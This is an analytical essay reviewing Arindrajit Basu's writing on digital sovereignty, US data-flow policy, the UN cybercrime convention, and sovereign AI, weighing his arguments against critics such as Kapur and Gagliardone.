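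The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. States can sign until the end of 2026, and the treaty takes effect only after 40 have ratified it. In October 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), an American think tank, urged the US government to promote the Budapest Convention instead and to prepare for authoritarian governments to use the new treaty against dissidents.

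The treaty keeps some of the powers that worried Sukumar and Basu, such as letting a country claim jurisdiction over crimes committed abroad against its citizens. In an example from Scher-Zagier (2025), Russia could ask Turkey to help arrest and extradite an American journalist who reports that a US company has exposed Russians' personal data. But Russia also accepted a clause on settling disputes in court, and Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* points out that other countries might use that clause to bring Russia before the International Court of Justice over its cyber operations.

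### The American turn

The United States had long been the main defender of free data flows. It was pressing India to drop data localisation in 2019, and at the WTO it proposed binding rules against the practice. It abruptly withdrew those proposals in October 2023. In *The China Gambit*, Sukumar and Basu (2025) asked why it did so while still promoting data flows through informal agreements.

They studied American policy documents and officials' statements from 2020 to 2024, along with seven informal initiatives, including the G7, a trade council with the European Union, and the Quad, a partnership with India, Japan and Australia, and put the events on a timeline. They argue that the US government had come to fear what China might do with Americans' data, and that informal agreements avoided two problems with binding ones. A binding promise to let data flow could have got in the way of American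 restrictions, and allies that trade heavily with China might have refused a binding promise to restrict those flows.

The restrictions soon followed. In February 2024 President Biden ordered limits on sales of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern", and that year the government also acted against TikTok and Chinese technology in cars. The best evidence for the argument is that Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, defended the WTO withdrawal by saying that data flows into China but not back out.

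The timeline is weaker evidence. Sukumar and Basu write that a G7 statement on "trusted" data flows came only days before the withdrawal, but their table puts it five months earlier. Three of the seven initiatives had no defined programme on data flows, and the EU trade council did not focus on China. Sukumar and Basu acknowledge that worries about the power of large technology companies and workers' rights may also have influenced the decision. Their article shows that China was an important reason for the change, but not how important it was compared with the other reasons.

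Sukumar and Basu expected the second Trump administration to continue on the same course, making small deals with allies that let data move between them but keep it away from Chinese companies.

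## Why does Basu defend the language of digital sovereignty?

In a 1999 lecture at Fordham law school, the American human rights scholar Louis Henkin asked international lawyers to give up the word "sovereignty". He called it "that S word" and argued that governments had used it to protect their own control at the expense of human rights. By 2023 critics saw "digital sovereignty" in much the same way, as an excuse for governments to control the internet and an obstacle to a single open network. Basu (2023) tried to rescue the term in *Defending the 'S Word'*, published that November in the Carnegie collection by Feldstein and colleagues, alongside pieces on digital repression in Iran and Southeast Asia.

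Basu agrees with critics that states invoke sovereignty to avoid their duties under international law and to excuse repression. But he calls sovereignty an "essentially contested concept", meaning that people who use the term are also arguing over what it means, and rejects the idea that it is a settled doctrine they must either accept or drop. He thinks this flexibility helps explain why the concept has survived many calls to abandon it. He therefore looks at each use separately and asks whether the state is reducing an existing imbalance of power or entrenching it.

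### How weaker states took up the word

European empires claimed sovereignty for themselves but denied it to the peoples they colonised, arguing that these peoples had different cultures and forms of government. This helped the empires justify taking land and property. After the Second World War, newly independent countries invoked sovereignty against their former rulers. Basu's main example is Resolution 1803 of the UN General Assembly, passed in 1962, on "permanent sovereignty over natural resources". A new state could cite this principle when, for example, a foreign company still held a copper mine under a colonial concession.

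The language of sovereignty helped former colonies make a claim but did much less to help them enforce it. In Basu's account, richer countries then used international law to protect investments that dated from colonial times, and later global rules favoured large companies. He quotes Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first leader, on states that look independent while outsiders direct their economies.

In a companion article for SDG Action, *Digital sovereignty can further human rights*, Basu mistakenly writes that European colonisers coined the term "sovereignty" in the 17th and 18th centuries. The French jurist Jean Bodin had already published the classic account of sovereignty in 1576, and his subject was monarchy. The error doesn't undermine Basu's argument, which depends on how colonisers used the word rather than who invented it.

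In the 1990s many people hoped the internet would escape sovereignty. Basu points out that this suited the United States, which saw a decentralised internet as a way to spread American ideals and left its technology companies largely unregulated. China then built the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and joined Russia in claiming state control over everything online within a country's territory. European governments and India later took up the language of sovereignty for their own purposes.

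Dropping the word, Basu argues, would leave the internet's imbalances of power in place. He describes four:

- **Between states:** The United States had 2,701 data centres when he wrote, and Germany, in second place, had 487. A count of buildings ignores their size and owners, but the gap is large. The United States and China also compete over undersea cables and technical standards, and both spy on foreigners through infrastructure they control.
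- **Between companies and their users:** Weak privacy laws let companies collect and sell personal data. Basu draws on Shoshana Zuboff, an American scholar who calls this business "surveillance capitalism".
- **Between large and small companies:** Competition law has not caught up with the ways big platforms can abuse their position, although Basu thinks two recent European Union laws are promising.
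- **Between states and their own people:** Governments shut down the internet, censor it and use it for mass surveillance. Citizens need working courts and constitutional limits to resist.

### Applying the test

The Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, regard data about themselves as part of their cultural heritage. According to the SDG Action article, they have used legal processes to ensure that their health data is collected and stored in line with Māori values. This use of sovereignty is easy to defend because a community with little power is making a claim against institutions with much more. It also shows that groups other than states can claim sovereignty. Basu gives Brazil's Homeless Workers Movement as another example.

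An internet shutdown fails just as clearly. In the 2025 collection by Feldstein and colleagues, 'Gbenga Sesan, who runs the African digital rights organisation Paradigm Initiative, cites an estimate that the shutdown in Kashmir that began in 2019 cost the region $2.4 billion over 213 days. India, Myanmar, Pakistan and Russia accounted for about 71 per cent of the world's 296 recorded shutdowns in 2024. A government that shuts down the internet is using its control of the network against people who have no comparable way to respond, even if it says it is keeping order. Sesan found no demonstrated improvement in security from the Indian shutdowns of 2023.

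India's ban on Chinese apps is harder to judge. Basu mentions it as an example of sovereignty language in use and calls the security risks "alleged", but he does not apply his test to it. Between states, the ban probably reduced an imbalance, since it limited the reach of a more powerful neighbour with which India had just had a border clash. Between companies, it removed some large competitors, which may have helped Indian start-ups but also the American platforms that remained. Between the state and its people, it took away services that Indians had chosen to use and confirmed that the government could do so.

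Basu's question has no single answer here, because he does not say which imbalance matters most when they conflict. The ban would mostly affect China's power if the government published evidence against each app and let companies and users challenge the ban in court. Without those safeguards, it would also increase the government's power at home.

The European case in the SDG Action article is more straightforward. The European Court of Justice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because American intelligence agencies could search foreigners' data without adequate limits. Europe asserted control over its data to uphold a charter of individual rights.

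Basu also approves of developing countries that resist binding rules on digital trade. Such rules could prevent a government from demanding a program's source code to audit it, or from charging customs duties on electronic transmissions. He credits the United States with using the same argument when it turned against such rules, and stresses the campaign by workers' rights activists and progressive politicians. His account of the American shift is less convincing, because the United States is the strongest digital power and Basu's later article with Sukumar puts more weight on the country's fear of China.

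### The case against the word

The critics have a strong case. *Splintered Speech*, by the writers' organisation PEN America, warns that authoritarian leaders have used "sovereignty" to expand state power through rhetoric, law and technology, at the expense of free expression and privacy. In an essay printed directly after Basu's in the 2023 collection, Iginio Gagliardone, a media scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, described how this can work. Governments that censored the internet in its early days tended to deny it or blame technical faults, because they feared international condemnation. They have since become bolder. African governments have not named China as their inspiration, but Beijing's principle that every country's concerns about internet security deserve respect seems to have gained ground.

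On this view, the word does harm even if a government would have censored anyway, because it makes censorship less embarrassing. Democracies may add to the problem by making the word respectable. Asmolov (2026) extends the worry to AI in *How authoritarian ideas about AI governance shape global debates*, arguing that authoritarian states can exert influence by shaping how other countries think AI should be governed.

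Sovereignty policies can also fail to deliver autonomy. In 2021 South Africa's government proposed keeping data generated in the country under national control, but it greatly weakened those provisions in the final policy, published three years later. In his 2025 Carnegie essay, Gagliardone reports that large technology companies had opposed the provisions, and notes that the companies might have moved to markets such as Kenya, Nigeria or Egypt. He also thinks the draft was mistaken about the value of data, which earns little for an owner who cannot use it. Grohmann (2026), in *Reframing Impact*, describes companies elsewhere that sell sovereignty by installing a local cloud and telling the government it is now sovereign, while keeping ownership of the data centres.

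Akash Kapur combines both parts of the objection in *From Digital Sovereignty to Digital Agency*, a brief from New America's Planetary Politics programme, where Basu is also a fellow. Kapur accepts that sovereignty appeals to countries that want freedom and a fairer share of the digital economy, but warns that it can also enable "authoritarianism, repression, and surveillance", split up the internet and defeat its own purpose. He proposes replacing it with "digital agency", which would recognise the rights and needs of communities and individuals as well as those of governments. He wants institutions that let more people take part in decisions, cheap technology that people can adapt locally, and education and money to help them use both.

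Basu replies that sovereignty must go together with human rights. Rights give people a claim against their own government, and sovereignty gives a small state or a community a claim against a bigger power. He argues that rights alone are not enough, because concentrated power makes it harder for weaker people to assert them.

This is a good answer to Henkin, because without the word "sovereignty" governments could still censor in the name of public order, while small states would lose a useful argument. It is a weaker answer to the worry about respectability, because Basu's test helps a critic explain why a shutdown is an abuse but cannot stop one. To stop abuses, he relies on courts, constitutional checks and international human rights law, which tend to be weakest where governments abuse sovereignty most. His reply also does little about failed attempts at autonomy, since a government could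 respect everyone's rights and still rent its "sovereign" cloud from a foreign company.

Kapur's alternative, "digital agency", also has a practical drawback because it lacks the legal standing of sovereignty. International law already recognises states as sovereign equals, so a small country can cite that principle in a negotiation. Basu and Kapur both want communities to have a say, but they disagree mainly over whether the legal and political force of "sovereignty" is worth the risk of abuse.

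### Sovereignty over AI

Gagliardone's 2025 essay on AI in Africa names Basu's work among the essays it builds on. He distinguishes "lock-out" sovereignty, which uses censorship and firewalls to protect a country from outside threats, from "lock-in" sovereignty, in which a state seeks to access and control data produced at home. He does not use Basu's test, but his Kenyan example fits it well.

Meta and OpenAI had outsourced content moderation and AI training work to Sama, a company with an office in Nairobi. In 2022, after a South African employee named Daniel Motaung spoke out, TIME reported that Sama paid some workers as little as $1.50 an hour to review graphic and traumatic material. Kenyan courts later recognised Meta as the moderators' "true employer", which made it harder for the company to avoid responsibility by using a contractor. Kenya, which has much less economic power than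 the United States, was using its own courts to protect workers from an American company, so sovereignty and rights supported each other.

Gagliardone goes further than Basu in suggesting a replacement for competition between national policies. Under his "networked sovereignty", African countries would share data, infrastructure and skilled people. He takes the idea from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe, who describes precolonial Africa as a place where networks mattered more than borders. The idea has a small precedent in the telecoms company Celtel, which in 2006 let customers in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda call across borders at local rates, but few African leaders or companies followed its example.

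Luca Belli, a law scholar in Rio de Janeiro, moves the idea of sovereignty closer to Kapur's "agency" in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026). He does not expect most countries to produce every part of an AI system, from chips to models. A country has agency if it can still make choices that matter, such as switching suppliers or setting conditions on them. Belli would ask whether a project sold as "sovereign" increases a country's ability to choose, reduces its dependence on one supplier, and stays open without creating new weaknesses. These questions address the failed bids for autonomy that Basu's test largely misses.

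A supercomputer planned for India shows how mixed the answers can be. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, reports that it will be built with Emirati money and American chips, but Indian rules will apply and the data will stay in India. Indian researchers will have more computing power, and the government will have a say over its use. India will still depend on American suppliers, which by early 2026 had also provided all 38,000 specialised AI chips in the government's computing facility.

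### What Basu asked of Washington

Basu's essay in the 2025 collection, *The United States Should Re-embrace "Digital Solidarity"*, addresses the strongest state in the digital economy and compares two speeches. In May 2024 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, told a security conference in San Francisco that "digital solidarity" would be the "North Star" of American digital policy abroad. Under the accompanying strategy, this meant working with other countries on shared goals, helping them build their skills and institutions, and giving mutual support. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that the United States led in AI and intended to stay ahead. He warned other countries against authoritarian suppliers but offered them few reasons to choose America. The US government then refused to sign the summit's declaration, in Basu's view because it referred to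 regulation.

Basu preferred Blinken's approach, solidarity, because it let American officials work with a country on supply chains or security standards even if that country did not share the whole American vision. In his view, American officials fifteen years earlier had taken for granted that the internet would become more open and liberal everywhere.

He made two requests of the Trump administration. The first was to offer developing countries technology that is better and cheaper than China's and protects digital rights. He argued that these countries choose suppliers by price, quality and risk, and rarely by ideology. India was comfortable buying from Huawei until its border clash with China, and many Indonesians think the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, are no better than China on surveillance.

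Basu takes as his model Open RAN, a non-proprietary system for mobile networks that the United States has promoted in India, Indonesia and the Philippines. He admits that the evidence is mixed. Some experts say it has not reduced Chinese companies' share of the 5G market, while others expect it to become commercially viable with 6G.

Second, he asked the United States to stay in international institutions and help write the rules. In 2024, the United States had brokered a UN resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus. The resolution also covered the digital divide and data governance, which matter to developing countries. Basu warned that an American withdrawal would help governments that want more state control of the internet. If Washington did not listen, he hoped campaigners would keep supporting one another across borders, as the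 #KeepItOn coalition does against internet shutdowns.

This is slightly at odds with his earlier defence of sovereignty. Pablo Chavez, a technology policy expert, had proposed the term "digital solidarity" in CNAS's *Toward Digital Solidarity* (2022) as an alternative to digital sovereignty, which he associated with self-sufficiency and closed systems. Lawfare's interview with Chavez about Blinken's strategy also covered Basu's "S word" essay.

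The two positions are compatible if solidarity means that a powerful country respects what weaker ones want. But Basu now argues mainly from American interests, and cheaper American products could replace dependence on China with dependence on the United States. Open RAN reduces that risk because operators can combine equipment from different suppliers. *Digital Solidarity in U.S. Foreign Policy* (2024), another response to Blinken, proposed a narrower technology contest and talks with China on standards. Basu still wanted a coalition to counter Chinese influence.

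By February 2026 the Trump administration was also using the language of sovereignty. According to Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), it was offering to help other countries build "sovereign AI" with American technology. Partners could decide how to set up the systems and which rules to apply, but the advanced chips, leading models and cloud services would remain American or under American control. This partly meets Basu's first request, since it gives countries an alternative to Chinese suppliers. By his test, though, it would leave much of the imbalance between states in place.

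The offer came as New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in its series held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Basu does not seem to have published an essay on the summit. According to Carnegie's summary of his newer essay, *China's Pivot on Global AI*, he argues that China's AI diplomacy is moving beyond infrastructure and technical standards and that China is now trying to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance. That would mean an American withdrawal from those institutions would do more harm than seemed likely when he warned against it in 2025.
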